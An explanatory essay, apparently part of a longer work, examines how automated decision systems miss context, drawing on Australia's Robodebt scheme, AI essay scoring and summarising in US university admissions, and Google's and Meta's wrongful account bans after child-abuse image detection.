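Recipients with irregular shifts made mistakes in their declarations, and some of them owed money, so the department couldn't abandon every enquiry that went unanswered. But it still had the power to ask employers, and could have used it in a smaller number of more doubtful cases, although this would have meant giving up much of the promised saving. Some debts may have been smaller than the cost of recovering them, but the commission could not establish how many.

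The department reported that about 80% of its initial letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the scheme's error rate. But a letter that led to no debt could still have been a reasonable query. The more serious errors were among the 80%, which included debts that the department had calculated by averaging and never checked.

### Warnings from lawyers, staff and tribunals

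In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, warned that averaged debts might be inconsistent with the legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a brief in February 2015 that mentioned the need to change the law. In the proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later, officials did not explicitly mention averaging and wrote that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. The commission found that this was likely to mislead ministers who had not followed the proposal's development.

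In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, an internal help desk and more senior managers that staff could not identify all the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. A year later, as newspapers ran many stories about false debts, she emailed her concerns to Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with them. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, later required a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging, but he left averaging in place.

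The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from his office, then handed it over with an explanation that the commission called dishonest. The Ombudsman reported that the system's debts were accurate based on the information available, and ministers used his report to defend the scheme.

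Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some succeeded. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal. It followed the tribunal's directions in individual cases but went on averaging in all the others. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

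In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services, in a draft advice, that it was not permissible to determine someone's entitlement by averaging employers' yearly figures. The department never obtained a final version. The government changed course only after two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged figures could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. It settled Amato's case with a court declaration that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged tax data that a debt existed.

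### What frontline staff can oversee

Taylor distrusted the system and told her managers why, so she did not show automation bias, but she had no authority to change the system. Experiments such as the one by Beck and colleagues test whether a reviewer notices an error, but noticing it is of limited use if nobody acts on the reviewer's report.

In research on frontline staff, *context* can also mean the conditions in which they work. In *How context matters* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska examines how far frontline welfare staff can oversee automated decisions. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems, and had neither conceptualised nor systematically investigated the contextual factors that also shape how caseworkers supervise them. The article provides a framework for studying those factors.

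This seems the right emphasis for Robodebt. Taylor would have needed time to investigate, evidence from employers and a manager with the power to suspend averaging. More training in how to spot mistakes would not have helped her much. AUTO-WELF (2025), a policy brief from a research project on automation in welfare, adds that caseworkers have to keep adapting to new systems and to changing demands from their organisations, and that new software often changes their tasks and responsibilities. This happened at Human Services in 2018, when so many recipients needed help that it had to abandon its plan to conduct almost all reviews online and hired agency workers to fill the gaps.

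### Repayments and compensation

After further advice that it was bound to lose part of a class action, the government announced in 2020 that it would cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

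Repaying the money didn't compensate people for the distress. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and it criticised the department for not reviewing the whole scheme in response.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, and the claimants received about A$112 million in 2022. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, that settlement did not take account of what the royal commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Rowland said in her announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services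 Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services. With about 125,000 registered claimants, the average is roughly A$3,800 each. Claimants who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments should begin in mid-2028.

### Reform since the inquiry

Two of the royal commission's 57 recommendations dealt directly with automated decisions. The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language and independent experts could examine the rules. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

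Australia still lacks such a framework, whereas European law already restricts some fully automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the government had put the attorney-general in charge of developing the framework. A public consultation ended in January 2025, but in November 2026 there was still no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Disclosure is also poor. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

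In aged care, the government has introduced another system that staff cannot correct. Since November 2025, assessors have had to enter information about each older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines the person's level of funding. iTnews reports that the tool classified many people for less support after they asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened, and that assessors could not override the result. By July 2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not.

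Parliament is also considering opposing proposals on automating discretion. A government bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). That provision alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt, since dividing a yearly income by 26 requires no discretion. The summary also lists a ban on unlawful automation, which more closely addresses what went wrong.

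The employment department planned to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties in late October 2026. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply social security policy correctly. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the department promised IT changes and better guidance and training for the restart. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

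## AI readers in university admissions

Selective American universities usually practise *holistic review*, judging an applicant's whole file instead of admitting everyone above a certain grade. The file may include essays, activities and teachers' letters as well as grades. Readers try to interpret all of it in light of the applicant's circumstances, such as the courses their school offers or the demands of a job or family, which are the examples in Vanderbilt's guide for applicants, *Expert Advice*. England's 2020 grading model received no individual evidence of this kind. Reading such evidence takes a long time. Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays* reports that each application to the University of Michigan's business school takes half an hour, and that the university spends $500,000 a year on part-time readers.

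Several universities now use AI for some of the reading of applications. They stress that people still decide whom to admit, so the tools are officially decision support. But some tools score an applicant's file, some add to it and some shorten it, which affects how much the person deciding knows about the applicant.

### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Virginia Tech, a public university, received a record 57,622 first-year applications for about 7,000 places in autumn 2025. Applicants answer four questions in up to 120 words each. Juan Espinoza, who is in charge of enrolment, told Forbes in an interview reposted by COWC as *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays* that grades, course difficulty and choice of major matter most. The short essays add something more for certain majors.

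Two people used to score each essay from 1 to 12, and a third read it if their scores were more than four points apart. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describes the procedure that replaced this in the admissions cycle that opened in August 2025:

1. A member of the admissions team scores the essay.
2. A language model scores it too. University researchers trained and tested the model for this purpose.
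3. If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay.
4. Admissions staff decide on the application as a whole.

The university says that its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but the FAQs include no figures. It is also unclear from them whether the first reader sees the model's score before giving their own. If the reader does, automation bias could make the check much weaker, because a reader drawn towards the model's score will rarely differ from it by three points.

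Espinoza expected the new system to save at least 8,000 hours. The 57,622 applicants wrote 230,488 essays, and at his estimate of two minutes each, reading them all once would take about 7,700 hours. He probably rounded the number of essays up to 250,000, which gives about 8,300 hours. The figure of nearly 500,000 essays in some reports seems to include each essay twice because two people read it.

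The estimate also leaves out the stricter threshold, which sends more essays to another person. Suppose that human and model scores both vary around the right score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Two scores then differ by more than four points for about 3% of essays, but by more than two points for about 24%. After allowing for the extra readings, the university saves about 6,100 hours. If the model's errors are a third as large, 11% of essays need a second person and the saving is about 7,100 hours. So the system very likely saves thousands of hours, but probably not 8,000.

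Espinoza said the system had saved about 8,000 hours so far, according to a January 2026 Bloomberg report published in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg as *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ*. This may be his earlier forecast, since the number is the same. The university also planned to announce decisions in late January, about a month earlier than usual. These results concern speed, and it would be more informative to know how often the model and the first reader disagreed and which of them the second person then supported.

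Virginia Tech's *Dates & Deadlines for 2026-2027* lists 15 November as the early application deadline for the second AI cycle. The university had moved the deadline to 1 November for the first AI cycle to speed up its decisions.

Virginia Tech had more than one option for handling the growth in applications. UCLA received more than 145,000 first-year applications, about two and a half times as many as Virginia Tech, and has two trained people evaluate every applicant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026). UCLA employs more than 300 readers. Virginia Tech had relied on 200 to 300 faculty and staff volunteers for the second reading, so the AI mostly saves volunteers' time, roughly 25 to 40 hours each.

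### What the two-point threshold detects

Suppose Caleb applies to Virginia Tech. Asked how he contributes to a community that is important to him, he writes about helping at a farm stand on Saturdays. He doesn't mention that he has been looking after two younger brothers since his mother fell ill, because he thinks of this as a family matter. The human reader gives the essay a 6, the model gives it a 7, and nobody else reads it.

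The two scores agree because both readers lack the same fact. Let $t$ be the score that a fully informed reader would give, $b$ the error that both readers share, and $e_h$ and $e_m$ the errors that the human and the model make separately. Then the human score $h$ and the model's score $m$ are

$$h = t + b + e_h \qquad m = t + b + e_m$$

and the difference between them is

$$h - m = e_h - e_m$$

An error that both readers make doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Caleb's essay might deserve a 10 from someone who knew about his brothers, but even the strictest threshold wouldn't reveal this. Two human readers would also have missed it. But a model can share more errors with people than its separate score suggests, because it learns from their work. Virginia Tech trained its model on past essays and the scoring criteria. If the university also used past readers' scores, the model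 may have learned to undervalue what those readers undervalued.

Small errors can also add up. If a strict reader gives every essay two points less than it deserves and the model scores correctly, the gap is always too small to trigger a second reading. If that person reads all four of an applicant's essays and the university totals the scores, the applicant loses 8 points out of 48.

The threshold does detect carelessness. If a tired reader gives a 4 to an essay that deserves a 9, the score will probably differ enough from the model's that another person will correct it. The threshold can also help when only one reader understands the context. Suppose an applicant from a family of seasonal farmworkers writes that she "did the tomatoes before school". A reader who grew up nearby may know how early those mornings start and give her an 11, while the model gives her a 7. The outcome then depends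 heavily on the second person, who may not know what that work involves.

Virginia Tech could look for errors that both readers made by checking a random sample of the essays on which they agreed. A 1% sample would be about 2,300 essays, or 77 hours of reading. The checkers would need more than the 120 words that the readers saw, so they would have to see the rest of the file or perhaps telephone the school.

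### Interviews, writing measures and summaries

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses AI to collect information that isn't in the application file. Applicants who submit a research project answer an AI voice's questions about it in a video interview, much like a thesis defence. Faculty and admissions officers then review the recording. The tool, VIVA, made by the company InitialView, helped screen about 10% of recent early applicants. Caltech wants to know whether students understand and care about the work they have submitted, which is hard to tell from a polished paper.

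Caltech's reviewers can watch the applicant for themselves, so they can more easily notice that a question was confusing or that a hesitant student gave a good answer. But the interviewer asks about research, so a student who had to give up a project to look after a parent may have nothing to submit and therefore never get an interview.

At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), AI evaluated the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays. Many applicants and parents objected after the student newspaper reported this in January 2025. UNC then updated its website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application comprehensively. Grammar is a fairly poor proxy for what a university wants to learn from a personal essay. Michigan's business school, for instance, reads essays to find out what applicants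 have learned, and leaves writing skills to a compulsory first-year course.

UNC has since dropped its supplemental essays, which a university sets for its own applicants, although students still submit a general personal essay. Georgia Tech has done the same. In WSB-TV's *Georgia universities remove essay requirements as applicant numbers rise*, Georgia Tech's admissions director attributes this partly to AI, but also to the abundance of advice on what admissions officers like, which makes the essays sound alike. Dropping an essay saves more time than having a model read it, but it also removes a place where someone like Caleb might have explained his circumstances.

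Stony Brook University in New York is testing a tool that summarizes essays and recommendation letters. Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that the university hopes the summaries will draw attention to facts such as an applicant's illness, the death of a parent or the care of younger siblings. Like Meehl's broken leg, any of these can completely change how an officer should interpret a year of poor grades. This makes Stony Brook's tool the most direct attempt of the four to reduce context-blindness.

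But a summary has to leave things out, and the model determines which. Suppose Caleb also applies to Stony Brook, and his school counsellor writes that he "has carried a lot at home since the spring". This helps him only if the model interprets the phrase as a possible reference to a family illness and not just praise, treats it as relevant to admission, and makes it prominent enough for an officer to go back to the letter. Otherwise the officer reads a fluent account of a boy whose grades fell in the spring and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

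Suppose 100 applicants have a circumstance like this somewhere in their files. An officer who reads every page in a hurry notices 70 of them, while one who reads only the summaries learns of 90. An officer who reads both learns of 97, if the officer and the summaries miss cases independently. Using the summaries in addition to reading the files helps most, but a university that wants to save time will be tempted to use them instead. The ten applicants whom the summaries miss may also have something in common, such as a reluctance to describe private troubles plainly. Stony Brook could measure how much the summaries miss by having staff read a sample of complete files without them and count the important facts that the model left out.

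Syracuse University has announced a similar system. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*, AI will do the first review of transcripts, put grades on a common scale, gather information about the applicant's school and attach a short summary. Admissions readers can also ask the AI questions about a file. Its answer might include the counsellor's remark about Caleb, but only if an officer notices that his grades fell and thinks to ask whether his letters mention any difficulties.

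### Research on AI scoring of applications

An earlier system, GRADE, did more than score essays. From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used this statistical program to help select PhD students. Waters and Miikkulainen (2014) explain that it learned from the committee's past decisions and estimated each new applicant's chance of admission. Reviewers could then concentrate on borderline cases, which cut total review time by at least 74%. The proxy target was the judgement of earlier committees, so the program could repeat their prejudices as well as their good sense. The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, after critics raised this objection, but said it did so because the program had become too difficult to maintain.

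*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest early test of language models on personal qualities. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 short essays about activities and jobs, and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, including leadership and a wish to help others. The researchers trained language models on these judgements, and the models reproduced them across demographic groups. The researchers then applied the models to a national sample of 309,594 applicants. Taken together, the scores improved predictions of who would graduate within six years, even after accounting for other information about the applicants.

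The graduation result is important because it compares the scores with something other than a reader's opinion, but it doesn't show that any particular applicant's score was accurate. A student may show great perseverance at home but write about the chess club, and the people whose judgements trained the model wouldn't have known about the perseverance either. Sidney D'Mello, one of the researchers, said in an article by his university, CU Boulder, that such tools should never replace experienced admissions officers, and that no college was using them at the time.

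Essays also reveal an applicant's social class. Alvero and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores*, analysed 240,000 essays from 60,000 applicants to the University of California. Family income was more strongly correlated with the essays' topics and style than with scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test. A model or a human reader could therefore favour richer applicants without being told their family income, and the study doesn't show which would do so more. It does suggest that shifting weight from tests to essays would not by itself make admissions independent of family income.

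Later studies of essay scoring give mixed results, and most tested models that are now old on writing that differs from admissions essays. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a correlation of 0.58 between GPT-4o's scores and human scores on 1,244 essays by non-native speakers, which means GPT-4o's scores accounted for about a third of the variation in the human scores. Huang and Wilson (2025) compared three language models with an older scoring program on 541 essays by third and fourth graders. With careful prompts that included examples, the language models agreed with human raters almost as closely as two human raters agreed with each other. The language models produced smaller disparities for pupils still learning English than the older program did, but did not eliminate them.

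Applicants use language models too. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) note in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* that these models may provide feedback to students who have little other help with their writing, but may also make students' voices more uniform. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, objects in the Bloomberg report that scoring essays by AI rewards predictability. If both concerns are justified, an applicant with an unusual story would have two reasons to tell it conventionally, and readers would learn less from it.

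### Consistency and disagreement about merit

Espinoza argues for the AI reader on the grounds that it is consistent, whereas people get tired and have bad days. This is a strong argument, though a limited one. An applicant should not lose a place because a volunteer read her essay late on a Friday, and if one reader gives an essay a 4 and another gives it a 9, at least one of them must be wrong by the university's own criteria.

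However, if a consistent model undervalues family duties, it does so for every applicant like Caleb, while a group of 250 volunteers will include some who looked after a brother or sister themselves. Even if the model makes fewer errors in total, they may fall on the same sort of applicant each time. The problem would be worse if many universities used similar models, because if one model misread an applicant, the others probably would too.

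Even when they are not tired, readers disagree about what *merit* should mean. One may think that caring for two brothers is as much a contribution to a community as founding a charity, while another may think that admissions should reward achievement, whatever the applicant's circumstances. Averaging their scores or training a model on them does not settle that question.

A language model can give weight to an applicant's background without anyone intending it to. *Rich Dad, Poor Lad* (Nghiem et al., 2025) tested four openly available models (Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) on 30,000 fictional applicants with realistic combinations of grades and family background. Across about five million prompts asking for admissions decisions, the models consistently favoured poorer applicants, even after the researchers controlled for academic performance. The preference was stronger when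 the models had to explain their decisions, and the explanations often cited a poor background as a reason to make allowances.

People would disagree about whether this is a bias or a proper regard for context. The models are small and out of date, and the applicants were fictional, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would do at Virginia Tech. But it is worrying that the seemingly technical choice of whether to ask for an explanation changed how much an applicant's poverty counted. A university that adopted such a model without testing it would be applying a policy on family income that nobody had chosen.

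People don't have to score every essay. Virginia Tech's administrators can decide what service to others means, write it into the criteria and have a model apply them. That could well be more accountable than leaving the question to hundreds of volunteers, each with a private view. But the university then has to know how the model weighs facts like Caleb's and be willing to defend or change the result.

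### Individual consideration after SFFA v. Harvard

American law gives less support for requiring a human reader than the term "holistic review" might suggest. In 2003 the Supreme Court decided two cases about race in admissions at the University of Michigan. *Gratz v. Bollinger* struck down an undergraduate system that automatically gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 of the 100 points needed for admission. *Grutter v. Bollinger* upheld the law school's system, which considered race as one factor in an individual review of each file. The Court therefore made individual review a condition for considering race, not a general right of every applicant.

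In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) (*SFFA v. Harvard*), the Supreme Court ruled that the race-conscious admissions systems at Harvard and UNC were unlawful. The ruling binds public universities under the Constitution and, under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, private universities that receive federal money. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, but they have to connect it to the applicant's character or abilities. For example, an applicant who overcame discrimination can get credit for courage or determination, but not for belonging to a racial group. Universities may not use essays to bring back the system the Court rejected.

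The Court didn't require universities to read essays, practise holistic review or employ human readers. Texas law still guarantees some applicants a place at a public university by class rank, and UT Austin's *Review & Decision Process* mentions this automatic admission as an exception to its individual review. A university could apparently use AI to score essays without violating *SFFA*, as long as the scoring did not discriminate by race.

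The rule on essays makes an AI reader's task harder. The model has to give credit for what an applicant did in response to discrimination, and none for the mention of race itself. A human reader has to make the same distinction but can explain afterwards what earned the credit, whereas nobody can tell that from a model's score of 9. Virginia Tech (2023) removed race and ethnicity as an explicit factor in its decisions after the ruling. Any university that trains a model on essay scores from before 2023 would have to check that the model hasn't learned to reward signs of an applicant's race. Deleting the answer to the question about race would not be enough, since applicants often describe their families and neighbourhoods in their essays.

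## Medical photographs, child-abuse detection and closed accounts

Google scans the photographs people store on its servers for images of child sexual abuse, and a person checks any suspected new image before the company acts. In 2021 this check failed a father in San Francisco. The moderator confirmed the software's flag because nothing in the picture showed why the father had taken it. Unlike Caleb, who didn't mention his brothers to his readers, the father twice told Google why he had taken the picture, but this made no difference.

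### From a sick child to a closed account

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) identifies the father only as Mark. One Friday night in February, he noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful, and he photographed it with his Android phone to track the swelling. His wife arranged a video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked for photographs for the doctor to see beforehand. His wife texted a few close-ups from Mark's phone to her own and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system. According to Gizmodo, the doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

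Mark's phone also copied his photographs automatically to Google's servers. The rest happened in this order, though Mark learned of the police investigation only ten months later:

1. Google's software flagged the photographs as possible child abuse images.
2. A human moderator looked at them and judged that they broke Google's rules.
3. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account. The notice linked to a list of possible reasons, one of which was child sexual abuse.
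4. Google reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, as federal law requires.
5. Mark filled in an appeal form and explained the infection. A few days later Google refused the appeal without giving a reason.
6. Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police served search warrants on Google for everything in his account. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred".
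7. In December the police wrote to tell Mark about the investigation. He appealed to Google again and attached the police report, and Google refused again.

Mark lost more than a decade of emails and contacts, and the photographs of his son's first years. His mobile phone plan was also with Google, so he lost his number and could not receive the security codes he needed to sign in to other companies' services. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his number and email address no longer worked.

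Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, later told the newspaper that the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness. The company had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers would recognise medical conditions in photographs. But Mark had noticed swelling, which someone who has never met the child may not be able to see in a close-up. Google's reviewers had also searched the rest of the account and found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. Like the photographs, the video did not show why it had been taken. The nurse had asked Mark's wife for the photographs, and they had reached the clinic from his wife's phone, so Google may have had no record of the request or the transfer.

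Cassio, a father in Houston, lost his Google account one day after Mark lost his, over photographs that a paediatrician had asked for. When a detective called him in, Cassio showed him his messages with the paediatrician. They contained the missing fact, and the detective, who was willing to look at them, quickly cleared him. Google still didn't restore the account.

A company may ban legal material, so the police findings did not oblige Google to restore either man's account. But Google's moderators were supposed to apply the federal definition of abuse material, so a police finding that no crime had occurred was at least a good reason to review the case again. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father recovered his account, though one got some of his data back from the police. A mother in Colorado recovered hers after four months, once The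 New York Times raised her case with Google.

### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Companies search for abuse images in two ways. The older is *hash matching*. Software turns an image that people have already confirmed as abuse into a short code, called a hash, and compares the codes of other images with it. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, can match slightly altered copies. Matching involves no judgement about what a picture shows, and a photograph that Mark took that evening could hardly match any confirmed image.

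In 2018 Google developed a *classifier*, software that uses patterns in earlier images to estimate whether a new one shows abuse. Unlike matching, it can find victims nobody is looking for yet, but it has to judge a picture by its appearance. The classifier flagged both fathers. The New York Times' reporter saw Mark's photographs and thought the decision to flag them was understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals.

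Matching can also miss context, because a match establishes what the image is but not why someone sent it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities. In 75% of them, the senders had no malicious purpose and had shared the images for reasons such as outrage or a bad joke. An image sent in outrage may still show real abuse, so the study doesn't quite support EFF's claim that scanning is inaccurate. EFF's other example supports that claim better. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known abuse images, and a manual review confirmed only 31.

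### Why most flags can be false

Even a very accurate classifier will produce mostly false flags if what it looks for is rare enough. Take some invented figures. A company scans 100 million new images, of which 1,000 are unlawful. Its software detects 99% of the unlawful images and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the lawful ones, or one in 10,000. It therefore flags 990 unlawful images and about 10,000 lawful ones, and the chance that a flagged image is unlawful is

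$$\frac{990}{990 + 10{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

The reason is the low *base rate*, the share of images that are unlawful, which here is one in 100,000. If it were one in 100, about 99% of the same software's flags would be correct.

An accuracy figure can therefore mean different things. EFF quotes Ylva Johansson, then a European commissioner, who wrote that the scanners she wanted companies to use were "significantly above 90%" accurate. If she meant that the scanners pass 90% of lawful images, they would wrongly flag about 10 million of the 100 million. If she meant that more than 90% of their flags are correct, they would be extremely good. EFF assumed something like the first meaning and predicted millions of false flags.

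Human review helps a great deal with most of these errors. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 false flags are photographs for doctors, and that the other 9,900 are mostly harmless scenes such as children on a beach. Moderators confirm 970 of the 990 unlawful images and wrongly confirm 99 of the 9,900 other images. They also confirm 80 of the 100 medical photographs, because these look like unlawful images. Of the 1,149 images they confirm, 84% are unlawful, compared with 9% of those the software flagged. But medical photographs rise from 1% of the false flags to 45% of the images wrongly confirmed. As moderators get better at recognising what a picture shows, more of their remaining mistakes are pictures whose meaning depends on facts the picture doesn't show.

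The company could instead flag only the images with the highest scores. If this reduced the false flags to 1,000 and the detection rate to 80%, moderators would have far fewer images to review, but the company would miss 200 unlawful images instead of 10. An explicit close-up like Mark's might well still be among the 1,000 false flags.

### The case for automated detection

Each of those 200 images could show a child who is still being abused. Missing that abuse is so harmful that a company can reasonably accept many false flags, as long as it corrects them before they do much damage.

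People could not do this work unaided. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the national clearing house, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). More than 2 million concerned photographs and videos containing abuse material, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children. That is about 28,000 reports a day from one company, which had to scan far more material to find them. The reports are not confirmed crimes. In 2021 the clearing house said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, including Mark's and Cassio's sons.

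Automation also protects the people who would otherwise have to look at the material. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, list this among the benefits of newer AI models, along with fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in less common languages (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

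EFF would prefer that companies not scan private files at all. It wants them to encrypt messages and backups so that only users can read them, and it wants the police to get a warrant. Encryption would have spared Mark, because Google could not have seen the photographs. It would also end most detection of new abuse images in private accounts. EFF suggests alternatives such as better reporting tools and the analysis of metadata (who sent what to whom, and when), but reporting depends on somebody noticing the abuse, and patterns in metadata may reveal less than the image. If companies keep scanning, it is more useful to ask what happens after a file is flagged.

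### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) sets out a theory of privacy that helps describe what the moderator couldn't see. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, which she calls *contextual integrity*, whereas many people think of it as secrecy. A "context" in her theory is a whole area of social life, such as health care or education, with its own roles, purposes and rules about who may tell what to whom. A patient keeps her privacy when she describes her symptoms to a doctor, but loses it if the doctor then tells her employer.

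To judge a flow of information, one has to specify five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes. These terms might be consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. The photographs of Mark's son travelled along two routes, and almost everything about them differed:

| | To the doctor | To Google and the police |
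|---|---|---|
| Subject | The boy | The boy |
| Sender | His parents | Mark's phone, then Google |
| Recipient | The clinic | Google's moderator, the clearing house, the police |
| Type of information | A symptom | A suspected abuse image |
| Terms | A nurse's request, in medical confidence | Automatic backup, then a legal duty to report |

The picture shows only the subject and, roughly, the type of information. Even the type depends on who sends the picture, to whom and on what terms. The same close-up shows a symptom when a parent sends it to a doctor and may be evidence of a crime when one stranger sends it to another. The moderator had to make a judgement that depended on these facts, but knew little or nothing about how the parents had used the picture.

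Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established rules, but a new flow of information that breaks them may still be justified. In her view, an evaluator should first compare the interests of the people affected, then consider wider values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the context itself. In health care, patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which may also harm other people's health. A parent who has read about Mark might hesitate to photograph a rash. But Nissenbaum accepts that, to contain a disease, doctors may have to share information against a patient's wishes, and American doctors must report suspected child abuse. So her theory doesn't rule out sending such a photograph to the police, though it counts strongly against treating the picture as if it had no medical purpose.

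She is also increasingly persuaded that the list should include a sixth item, the use to which the recipient puts the information. This item fits Google's role, because Mark's phone sent Google the photographs for storage and Google also used them to search for crimes. Google said that it scans only after the user takes an "affirmative action", and counted the phone's automatic backup as one. That is weak agreement, because a parent who turned on backup years ago was not thinking about the nurse's request.

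An abuser can also claim to have taken a picture for a doctor. Knowing the five items therefore helps only if someone can check them, as the Houston detective did when he read the paediatrician's messages.

### Wrongful bans at Meta

In 2025 more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly suspended their accounts, often for child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the case of a 21-year-old Texan it calls Lucia. Instagram suspended her account for just over two weeks without telling her which post was at fault. She guessed that it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Instagram restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office.

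A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and decided that he had broken the rules. In late July, Instagram apologised and told him that he had done nothing wrong. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him. Meta acknowledged that some Facebook Groups had been wrongly banned but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. The people in the BBC's cases came forward themselves, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. But Ryan's case is a second example of a human reviewer confirming a false accusation.

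The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from July 2026 on further complaints. Meta accused Camille Hanson, who teaches English online to nearly a million followers, of fraud and rejected her appeal a week later. It never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. To judge her case, Meta needed to know who had been using the accounts, which the images alone could not show. She sent identity documents and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn, without success until the newspaper intervened.

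Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) also claims that, in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Such gains are plausible for errors that come from haste or from misreading a picture or a slang term. But Meta tests its systems by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers see only the post, they will sometimes mistake a medical photograph for abuse, and a system that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct. To catch such errors, the test would need to include cases in which a later investigation established the truth.

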